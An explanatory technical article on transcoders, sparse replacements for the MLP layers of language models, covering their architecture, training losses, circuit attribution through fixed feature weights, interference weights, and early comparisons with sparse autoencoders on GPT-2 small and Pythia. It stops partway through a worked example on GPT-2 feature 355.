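# Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders: sparse replacements for the MLP layers of language models

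## Why MLP layers are hard to trace through

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active neural network trained to imitate a language model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer in a form that people can read. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the step-by-step computation inside a trained network. MLP layers have been a major obstacle to this in language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how to read the attention part of small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, but they left MLP layers out of most of the analysis because they had had much less success with them. By their count, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The share can be higher in newer designs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion of the larger model's 116.83 billion parameters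 as MLP parameters, about 98%, though only a small part of them run on any one token.

### The transformer block and the residual stream

A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It starts by mapping each token to a vector, the embedding, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps for layer $l$ and position $t$ roughly as follows, with $h$ running over the attention heads that work in parallel within the layer:

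$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

Both steps add their output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues called this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

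Tracing is possible because the stream is a sum. When a later component takes the dot product of the stream with some vector $r$, the dot product distributes over the sum. The result therefore splits exactly into a contribution from the embedding, a contribution from the first attention layer, and so on. Multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights". These describe a direct connection between the two layers on every text, because they contain only fixed parameters. The normalization step before each layer complicates this by rescaling the stream, so researchers often treat the scale as a constant for a given input.

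Some recent models replace the plain sum with hyper-connections, which keep several residual streams and learn how each layer reads from, writes to and mixes them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses a constrained version of this design, and *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models are increasingly adopting hyper-connections. Layers in these models still write by addition, but later mixing can reweight what they wrote, and the mixing coefficients can depend on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues built their method on the ordinary single stream, and the equations here assume it.

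### Attention: where from, and what

An attention head does two separable things. For each position $t$ it computes a set of weights $A_{t,s}$ over the current and earlier positions $s$. This is the attention pattern, and it determines where the head moves information from. The head also applies a fixed matrix to the stream at each source position, which determines what it moves. Its output at position $t$ is

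$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

where $W_O W_V$ is the value path. The pattern depends on the text in a nonlinear way. The value path is linear.

Elhage and colleagues use the split in a thought experiment. They run the model once, recording every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns fixed. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalization, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so tracing again means splitting sums. However, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note of their own method in *Circuit Tracing*, an analysis with frozen patterns accounts for the information that flows between positions but not for why the model moved it.

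### Inside an MLP layer

The classic MLP layer works in three steps. It multiplies the input by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times the width of the residual stream. It applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each of the resulting numbers, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Then it projects the result back to the original width:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x) = \sum_j \sigma\big(w^{\text{in}}_j\cdot x\big)\, w^{\text{out}}_j$$

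Each term $j$ is one neuron. Its input vector $w^{\text{in}}_j$ determines when it is active, and its output vector $w^{\text{out}}_j$ is what it adds to the stream. (Bias terms are left aside here.)

Most current models use a gated variant. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted one, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. In the same notation it reads

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[(W_{\text{up}}x)\odot \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big]$$

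where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. A neuron now has two input vectors, and its activation is a product of what the two of them pick up. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out a consequence: the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron may add its output vector on one text and subtract it on another. The gpt-oss models add a further input-dependent step. Each block of the larger one holds 128 separate MLPs, called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token.

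Fixing which ReLU neurons are on turns an MLP layer into a linear map, so the layer can be frozen for a single input, as attention can. But the map depends on which neurons are on, and that selection is a large part of what the layer computes. A frozen MLP layer therefore has no equivalent of an attention head's value path, which stays the same from text to text.

### Neurons, circuits and superposition

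Tracing aims to find a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour and is made of parts people can interpret. Neurons are the natural candidates for these parts, and researchers working on vision models had found meaningful circuits made of them. This approach worked less well in language models because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated concepts. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* gives one measure of the problem. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and the explanation captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. This low share partly reflects the limits of short explanations and of GPT-4's ability to write them, and work from 2026 suggests that neurons are more interpretable than researchers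 assumed at the time.

The leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, studied this in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction if it accepts some interference between them. When concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping ones seldom appear together, so the interference does little harm. If a layer stores concepts this way, each neuron helps represent many concepts, and each concept is spread over many neurons. Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, because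 they would also appear if a model had few concepts but stored them along directions that do not line up with its neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, and researchers train it to reproduce the activations it receives while using few hidden units at a time:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

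The training loss is $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the hidden units. Each hidden unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) that determines when it is active and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) that it adds to the output. The SAE therefore reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors, with non-negative weights. People can often recognize what a feature responds to, such as surnames or a piece of code syntax.

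### What lies between two features

With SAEs in hand, an obvious plan is to train one on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and then to ask which input features drive which output features. Take an input feature $i$ with activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and an output feature with encoder vector $e$. The output feature's activity depends on $e\cdot\text{MLP}(x)$. For a small change in $z_i$, the rate at which that quantity changes is

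$$\frac{\partial\,\big(e\cdot \text{MLP}(x)\big)}{\partial z_i} = \sum_j \big(e\cdot w^{\text{out}}_j\big)\;\sigma'\big(w^{\text{in}}_j\cdot x\big)\;\big(w^{\text{in}}_j\cdot d_i\big)$$

This formula presents two difficulties. First, it sums over all the neurons in the layer, and few of the terms are negligible because an SAE feature is usually a dense combination of neurons. Second, the outer two factors are fixed weights, but the middle factor, $\sigma'$, is the slope of the nonlinearity at the neuron's current input, which depends on everything in the stream at that position, including features unrelated to $i$.

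Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the consequence with surnames. Suppose an experimenter alters a Polish-surname feature before the MLP layer on one prompt and sees a later feature switch off. The Polish-surname feature evidently mattered on that prompt, but the experiment doesn't show whether an English-surname feature would also switch the later feature on, or whether the later feature is ever inactive when the Polish-surname feature is active.

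Two ReLU neurons are enough to produce the second case. Suppose the surname feature raises the inputs of neurons A and B by 1 each, and the later feature increases by 2 for each unit of A's activity and decreases by 2 for each unit of B's. On a prompt where A is already on and the rest of the text keeps B's input far below zero, the surname feature adds 2 to the later feature. On another prompt where A is on but an unrelated word has also pushed B's input above zero, the two effects cancel, even though the weights are the same. Averaging the effect over many prompts gives a single number for the link, but we wanted to know how the effect differs between prompts, and we can't recover that from the average.

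Before their work on transcoders, Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues measured how much the gradient varies in a real model (*Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features*, 2024). They used a two-layer model with 1,024 neurons per MLP layer and studied a feature in its second MLP layer that tends to be active inside strings such as `{'name': '`. They computed the feature's gradient with respect to the MLP input for 48 examples spread over the feature's activation range, then compared the gradients' directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 examples with the highest activation, but only 0.11 between those and the 24 with the lowest.

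These numbers partly support the SAE approach. Where the feature is strongly active, the gradients agree well enough that one averaged vector describes the link tolerably. The average fails on inputs that barely activate the feature, though, and those inputs are needed to learn what else could turn it on. Gradient analysis also misled the researchers at least once, implying that attention played no part in a feature for the token "'t" when removing the attention output showed that it did. All this comes from a two-week project on one- and two-layer models, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how severe it is in a large model. However, *Finding Sparse Linear Connections Between Features in LLMs* placed SAEs before and after an MLP layer in the small model Pythia-70M and found that a linear function could predict many of the later features from the earlier ones, despite the nonlinearity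 in between. A fixed set of weights may be enough for those features. For the rest, a general account has to deal with the neurons in some way, and transcoders do so by replacing them.

### Measuring a replacement

Any replacement for an MLP layer is an approximation, and four measures are commonly used to judge it. **L0**, the average number of features active per token, measures sparsity. A lower L0 means a person has fewer features to inspect. The training loss penalizes $\|z\|_1$ instead of L0 because a count of active features has no useful gradient.

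**Unexplained variance (FVU)** measures how far the replacement's output $\hat{y}$ lies from the true MLP output $y$, relative to how much the true output varies around its mean $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar{y}\|^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 0. A replacement that outputs the mean whatever the input scores 1.

The other two measures concern the model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The **increase in cross-entropy loss** is the model's loss on a large body of text with the replacement in place of the MLP layer, minus its loss on the same text with the original layer. For comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues also record the loss when the layer outputs only its mean. An increase of 0.05 is small if outputting the mean raises the loss by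 1, but poor if it raises the loss by only 0.06. The number of layers replaced at a time also matters, since errors can compound from one layer to the next, as Ameisen and colleagues note.

**KL divergence** compares the whole next-token distribution $p$ of the original model with the distribution $q$ of the modified one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. The KL divergence can show changes that don't affect the loss. For example, if the original model gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 40% and "tax" 10%, and the replacement swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "tax", the loss stays the same on a text that continues with "cat", but the KL divergence rises above 0.

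A replacement can score well on FVU but badly on the last two measures. For example, an MLP layer might output just two independent numbers: $u$, which is $+10$ or $-10$ with equal chance, and $v$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Later layers ignore $u$ and use $v$ to choose between "are" and "is", with a logit gap of 4, so the original model gives the right word a probability of 98%. The total variance is $100 + 1 = 101$. A replacement that copies $u$ exactly and always outputs 0 for $v$ has an FVU of only $1/101$, about 0.01, but the model now gives each word a probability of 50%. Its loss rises from 0.02 to 0.69, and the KL divergence is 0.60. A replacement that copies $v$ and outputs 0 for $u$ has an FVU of 0.99 but doesn't change any predictions. If a network had room for only one of the two numbers, training on squared error would make it keep $u$.

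## Replacing one MLP layer with a wide, sparse one (2023–2024)

Researchers can train a second, wider network to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, with only a few units active on any one token. They can then study those units instead of the layer's neurons.

The idea began as a side experiment in *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, where Marks and Mueller (2023) released SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M and the code to train them. The code had an option called "MLP stretchers", which they credited to Max Li. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, its features might correspond to the neurons of a much larger layer, which one could try to train directly. In their example, a network with 16,384 hidden units imitates an MLP with a 512-dimensional input and 1,024 neurons. They thought the results "seemed decent" but didn't take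 the idea further.

"Predicting Future Activations" (Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Olah, 2024), part of Anthropic's informal research notes *Circuits Updates*, describes networks that predict an MLP layer's output from the residual stream, and others that predict only the step across the MLP's nonlinearity. The researchers had also started on a version for attention layers. Both MLP versions gave interpretable features, though the researchers couldn't yet say whether these were better or worse than an SAE's. They saw an advantage for circuit analysis. If a sparse network takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, researchers can multiply its weights directly with those of earlier and later layers, as Elhage and colleagues had done for attention.

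Dunefsky and colleagues then turned the version that predicts the whole layer's output into a method. They call the network a transcoder.

### Architecture and loss

Let $x$ be the normalized vector that enters the MLP layer. A transcoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Write $e_i$ for row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder vector of feature $i$, and $d_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector. The same computation then reads

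$$\text{TC}(x) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i)\;d_i \;+\; b_{\text{dec}}$$

This is the formula for a classic MLP layer with ReLU neurons, so a transcoder is a wider, sparser MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream. That comes to 24,576 features for an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons, and 65,536 for a layer of Pythia-1.4B.

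An SAE has the same two equations, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input, such as the output of an MLP layer. A transcoder has to predict that output from the layer's input alone, so its features have to account for the nonlinear computation in between. Its encoder vectors are directions in the layer's input space, and its decoder vectors are directions in the layer's output space.

The training loss has two terms:

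$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The squared error trains the transcoder to match the MLP's output. Without the L1 penalty ($\lambda = 0$), a transcoder of a ReLU layer could reach zero error by copying the layer's neurons, which would make the layer no easier to interpret. The penalty is proportional to each feature's activation, so training keeps a feature on only where it lowers the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. If $\lambda$ is very large, every feature stays off and the transcoder can do no better than output the mean of the MLP's outputs. Useful transcoders have values of $\lambda$ between these extremes, and researchers usually train several with different values to see how much accuracy is lost at each level of sparsity.

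The language model stays frozen while the transcoder trains. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on 60 million tokens of web text, collected the MLP's inputs and outputs, and fitted the transcoder to them. This took about half an hour for GPT-2 small and three and a half hours for Pythia-1.4B on a single A100 GPU. The loss does not depend on the model's next-token predictions, so the mismatch between squared error and prediction quality described earlier applies to transcoders too.

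Training could also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. Halving a feature's encoder vector and bias while doubling its decoder vector halves the feature's penalty but leaves the output unchanged, and training could repeat this indefinitely. Marks and Mueller prevented this in their dictionaries by holding every decoder vector at length 1. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) instead multiplies each activation in its transcoder's penalty by the length of the corresponding decoder vector.

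### TopK and JumpReLU

Even with the loophole closed, the L1 penalty makes every active feature too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose that a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1 is active, and that an activation of 5 would reproduce the MLP's output exactly. The loss at activation $z$ is $(5-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 5 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the activation settles at 4.5. Shrinkage occurs because the penalty depends on how strongly features are active, while the researchers only wanted to limit how many are active. Two other activation functions, both taken from work on SAEs, control that number more directly.

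TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of the pre-activation vector $h = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$ and sets the others to zero:

$$\text{TopK}(h)_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } h_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Choosing $k$ sets L0 in advance, so the L1 penalty is unnecessary. OpenAI researchers introduced this method for SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), where they trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. A drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated the token is.

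JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(h)_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } h_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\theta_i = 0$, JumpReLU is plain ReLU. A higher threshold sets weak activations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The number of active features can vary from token to token, so JumpReLU still needs a sparsity penalty. A tiny change in the threshold usually doesn't change the output, which leaves no gradient for training the threshold. Researchers therefore use an approximate gradient when pre-activations are near the threshold.

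For pre-activations of 4, 1.5, 0.2 and −1, ReLU gives 4, 1.5, 0.2 and 0. TopK with $k=1$ leaves only the 4, and JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 leaves the 4 and the 1.5.

Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU in 2025. Turner and colleagues also used it in 2026, but kept an L1 penalty. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses ReLU transcoders, with 163,840 features per layer. The choice of activation function matters little for the circuit analysis below, because under all three functions an active feature's activation equals its pre-activation.

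### How one feature contributes to a later one

Take feature $j$ in the transcoder of layer $l'$ and ask what made it active on some token. If it is active, its activation is

$$z_j = e_j\cdot x^{(l')} + b_j$$

Leave normalization aside for a moment. The vector $x^{(l')}$ is then the residual stream at that point. Since the stream is a sum, the share that comes from the MLP layer of an earlier block $l$ is $e_j\cdot\text{MLP}^{(l)}(x^{(l)})$. If that layer's transcoder is a good approximation, it can stand in for the MLP:

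$$e_j\cdot \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}) \;\approx\; e_j\cdot\text{TC}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}) \;=\; \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j) \;+\; e_j\cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each term of the sum belongs to one feature of the earlier transcoder. The contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is therefore

$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\times\;\underbrace{(d_i\cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

Dunefsky and colleagues' central result is that one fixed number connects the two features, replacing the SAE formula's sum over neurons and their slopes. The text affects the earlier feature's contribution to the later one only through how active the earlier feature is.

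For example, if the earlier feature has the decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the later one has the encoder vector $(0.5, 1.0)$, the fixed weight is $0.6\times0.5 + 0.8\times1.0 = 1.1$. The earlier feature then contributes 3.3 to the later one on a prompt where its activation is 3, and 0.55 on a prompt where its activation is 0.5. Whether the later feature is active also depends on the rest of the sum. If everything else in the stream adds 0.4 and the bias is −2, the pre-activation is 1.7 on the first prompt, so the feature is on. On the second prompt it is −1.05, so the feature is off and the 0.55 has no effect.

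One can now look up the fixed weights of the Polish-surname and English-surname features from the earlier question. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a layer-6 feature whose two strongest fixed connections from layer 0 were with features for Eastern European and English surnames. They concluded that the layer-6 feature stands for surnames in general.

The dependence on context remains, but it is now in the activations. In the earlier two-neuron example, an unrelated word cancelled the surname's effect on the later feature. A transcoder could represent this with one feature for surnames, which raises the later feature, and another for surnames together with that word, which lowers it by the same amount. Both links are fixed, but whether the second feature is active depends on the input. Explaining why it is active requires looking at its encoder vector and the features that feed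 it. Moving the dependence into the activations helps only if the features are few enough and clear enough to read, which the algebra can't guarantee.

To correct for normalization, Dunefsky and colleagues estimate its scale for each input by comparing the vector's length before and after, and then treat that scale as a constant. At a given layer and token, the scale is the same for every source of input, so it changes the size of the contributions but not their order.

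The approximation in the derivation matters more. The true MLP output is the transcoder's output plus an error vector, and the error's dot product with $e_j$ can't be attributed to any feature. Even where the error is small, the fixed weights are the transcoder's. They describe the model's own computation only to the extent that the MLP layer computes its output in a similar way, and training the transcoder to match the layer's outputs doesn't ensure that.

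### Paths through attention heads

Features also affect later features at other token positions, by way of attention. Take a head that moves information from position $s$ to position $t$ with attention weight $A_{t,s}$ and value path $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Through this head, the stream at position $s$ contributes

$$A_{t,s}\;e_j\cdot(W_{OV}\,x_s) \;=\; A_{t,s}\;\big(W_{OV}^{\top}e_j\big)\cdot x_s$$

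to feature $j$ at position $t$. On the right-hand side, the vector $W_{OV}^{\top}e_j$ plays the part that $e_j$ played before. It is the direction that the later feature responds to, as seen from the other side of the head. Splitting $x_s$ into its sources as before gives the contribution of feature $i$ at position $s$:

$$z_i\;\times\;A_{t,s}\;\times\;\big(d_i\cdot W_{OV}^{\top}e_j\big)$$

The contribution now has two factors that depend on the text, the activation and the attention weight, and one fixed factor. In the earlier example, suppose the head's value path turns the decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0.8, 0.3)$. The fixed weight between the two features through the head is then $0.8\times0.5+0.3\times1.0 = 0.7$. With an activation of 3 and an attention weight of 0.4, the contribution is $3\times0.4\times0.7 = 0.84$.

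Dunefsky and colleagues, following Elhage and colleagues, hold the attention pattern fixed because earlier features can also change the pattern, and the effects of such a change can be very nonlinear. The method therefore misses any influence a feature has through the attention pattern. For example, if a feature's only role is to make a head attend to the surname instead of the word before it, the method gives that feature no credit for anything the head then copies.

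### De-embeddings

The token embedding is one of the terms in the residual stream, so the same dot product also links vocabulary tokens to features. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column per token. The vector

$$W_E^{\top}e_j$$

has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the direct effect of that token's embedding on feature $j$. Dunefsky and colleagues call it the feature's de-embedding. To compute it one needs no text at all. For one layer-0 feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens out of about 50,000 were `oglu`, `owsky`, `zyk`, `chenko` and `kowski`. These are endings of European surnames, most of them Polish, which suggests that the feature responds to such names.

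De-embeddings are most useful in layer 0, where features tend to respond to single tokens. Deeper features receive much of their input from the layers between them and the embedding, so a researcher first finds the layer-0 features with the largest fixed weights to the deep feature, then reads the de-embeddings of those layer-0 features. De-embedding the vector $W_{OV}^{\top}e_j$ also shows which tokens would affect a feature through a particular attention head.

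A de-embedding can still mislead. In a one-layer model, Turner and colleagues found a transcoder feature that is strongly active only on newline tokens inside repeated blocks of code. The newline token's direct weight to this feature was positive but unexpectedly weak, and hard to pick out among many others, while tokens for other kinds of whitespace had the strongest negative weights. Newlines and other whitespace attend to similar pieces of code, which raises the feature's input for all of them. The direct token weights then suppress the feature on everything except newlines. Someone reading only the most positive direct weights would have missed what the feature responds to.

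### Searching backwards for a circuit

After using the contributions of single features to find what drove feature $j$, one can do the same for each of the features that drove it. Dunefsky and colleagues automate this with a greedy search. The search starts from one feature active on one token of one prompt and computes the contribution of every possible source: each transcoder feature in an earlier layer at the same token, each earlier attention head paired with each token it can read from, and the token's own embedding. It keeps the $N$ largest contributions and discards the rest.

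For each source it keeps, the search replaces $e_j$ with a new vector for the next round. If the source is transcoder feature $i$, the new vector is $(d_i\cdot e_j)\,e_i$, which is the encoder vector of feature $i$ scaled by the fixed weight of the link already found. If the source is an attention head, the new vector is $A_{t,s}W_{OV}^{\top}e_j$. The search then computes contributions to the new vector in the same way, extends each path by one step, and again keeps only the $N$ best paths.

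In the same example, suppose a layer-0 feature has an activation of 2 and a fixed weight of 0.9 to the earlier feature. It contributes $2\times0.9 = 1.8$ of the earlier feature's activation of 3, and therefore $1.8\times1.1 = 1.98$ of the 3.3 that reach the final feature. The remaining 1.32 comes from other sources and from the bias.

After a set number of rounds, a second algorithm merges the paths into one graph. It gives each feature and each link the total contribution of all the paths that run through it, counting any segment shared by several paths only once. If the transcoders were perfect and the search kept every path, the links into each node would add up to that node's contribution. Neither condition holds in practice, so Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding nodes for the missing contribution, which later work made standard.

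The method takes little compute because it keeps only a few contributions, but the many small ones it discards may together matter more. The search, as written, also ranks contributions by signed value, so it keeps those that raised a feature's activation and drops those that lowered it. If a feature was only weakly active because something suppressed it, the resulting circuit would omit the suppression.

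### Interference between weights

The search works on one prompt. The fixed weights seem to describe the model on all prompts at once, but there are far too many of them, and many are meaningless.

The fixed weight between an earlier and a later feature is a dot product of two vectors, so it is almost never exactly zero. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and with 24,576 features in each there are about 40 billion such pairs, some of which will have large weights by accident. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.036 in size, but the largest between one direction and 24,576 random others will be around 0.15. The transcoder's loss does nothing to remove such weights, because a link between two features that are never active together has no effect on any output. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest fixed weights of a feature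 that promotes the names of games, many were to features with no clear connection to games.

Their remedy is to bring in data about which features are active together. Writing $w_{ij}$ for the fixed weight, the expected residual attribution is

$$w^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(z_j>0)\,z_i\big]\;w_{ij}$$

where the average runs over a large body of text and $\mathbf{1}(z_j>0)$ is 1 when the later feature is active and 0 otherwise. If two features have a weight of 1.1 and are both active on 1% of tokens, where the earlier one has an average activation of 3, the result is $0.01\times3\times1.1 = 0.033$. A pair with a weight of 5 that never occurs together gets 0. A variant, TWERA, weights each token by how active the later feature is, on the grounds that weak activations are often polysemantic:

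$$w^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_i]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\;w_{ij}$$

The game feature's strongest connections made much more sense when sorted by TWERA. But Ameisen and colleagues also noticed that some extremely small weights now ranked near the top, because the activation statistics affected the ranking more than the weights did. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are seldom active together, so the correction removes the link between them. And because TWERA uses activation statistics, its results describe the model on a particular body of text, which loses part of what made the fixed weights attractive.

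Turner and colleagues measured the problem in a model small enough for brute force, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder of 4,096 features. The model has about 331 million weights when written out as separate connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. For a sample of these weights, they measured how removing each one changed the loss, and they found helpful and harmful weights at every size. The largest direct weight from the token "IN", for instance, raises the probability that "utions" comes next, which never happens in the training text. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text did point to sensible Chinese continuations, but one can't tell from a weight's size alone whether it is helpful.

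They could delete the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's predictions and raise the loss by only 0.01. They still estimate that tens of percent of the weights are helpful, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. A model with one MLP layer has no links between transcoders, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the feature-to-feature weights of a deep model. But those weights pass through the same kind of bottleneck, and I see no reason to expect them to be cleaner.

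Most of this difficulty disappears for a single prompt, because an inactive feature contributes zero whatever its weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that avoiding interference was the main reason Anthropic's researchers went on to study circuits one prompt at a time.

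## The first tests of transcoders, on small models (2024)

A transcoder is useful for circuit analysis only if its output is close to the MLP layer's and people can interpret its features. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on both counts in 2024. They then tried their circuit search on individual features of GPT-2 small and on one behaviour that other researchers had already mapped.

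### Loss at a given sparsity

The first test used one layer from each of three models: layer 8 of GPT-2 small, layer 15 of Pythia-410M and layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B. For each layer, Dunefsky and colleagues trained several transcoders, and several SAEs that reconstructed the MLP's output, with different values of the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. They then put each network into its model, ran the model on 3.2 million tokens of web text, and plotted the model's loss against the network's L0. Comparing the resulting curves for the two methods is fairer than comparing one transcoder with one SAE, because either method can lower the loss by using more features.

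On all three models, transcoders matched or beat the SAEs, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger ones. This was true even though the transcoders had the harder task, since the SAEs received as input the same output they had to reproduce.

Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs because they lacked the compute for a second search. This favoured transcoders in the comparison. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with other settings.

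For each model, the plotted losses also span roughly 0.1 or less, from the original model to a version in which the MLP layer outputs only its mean. These models predict text almost as well without any information from one MLP layer, so even a poor replacement adds little to the loss.

### Rating features blind

For the second test, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE for the same layer. They used an SAE that reconstructs the MLP's input because the test concerned when features are active, and a transcoder's encoder also reads that input. They collected the texts that activated each feature most strongly and shuffled the 100 features together. One of the researchers judged whether each feature's texts had a recognizable pattern, without knowing which network the feature came from.

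| Judgement | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features of each kind, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The result supports the researchers' conclusion that the two kinds are about equally interpretable, but it doesn't show that transcoder features are better.

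The rater marked 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features as "context-free", compared with only 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder features. Context-free features seemed to respond to one particular token regardless of the text around it. One possible reason for the difference is that an SAE on the MLP's input has to reproduce everything in the residual stream, including which token is present, while a transcoder needs only the information that affects the MLP's output.

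The ratings depend on the texts that activate each feature most strongly. A feature can look clear in those texts and still respond more weakly to unrelated things, which this test would not detect.

### Working out a feature from its circuit

Interpretable features don't guarantee interpretable circuits. To test the circuits, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one responds to before reading any text that activates it. Reading the texts first would have made the test too easy, because someone who already believes that a feature is about citations will tend to look for a circuit that confirms this and may ignore parts that don't fit.

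Under the rules, the researchers could run the model on prompts from a dataset and compute activations and circuits, but they could refer to prompts and tokens only by number. They could also use anything that depends on the weights alone, including the fixed weights between features and the de-embeddings, which list the vocabulary tokens that affect a feature most directly.

Their main example is feature 355. They listed the numbers of the prompts that activated it most and began with prompt 5701, where the feature has an activation of 11.91 at token 37. The greedy search found contributions from token 37 and several earlier tokens, including 31, 35 and 36.

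Two layer-0 features contributed strongly at token 37, and both had variants of the semicolon at the top of their de-embeddings. A layer-6 feature also contributed there, and its strongest fixed connections from layer 0 included the same two features. Token 37 was therefore probably a semicolon.

The other contributions came through attention heads:

- At token 36, a layer-0 feature whose top de-embeddings were years such as 1973 and 1966.
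- At token 35, the layer-6 surname feature from the earlier example.
- At token 31, a layer-0 feature whose top de-embedding was an opening parenthesis.

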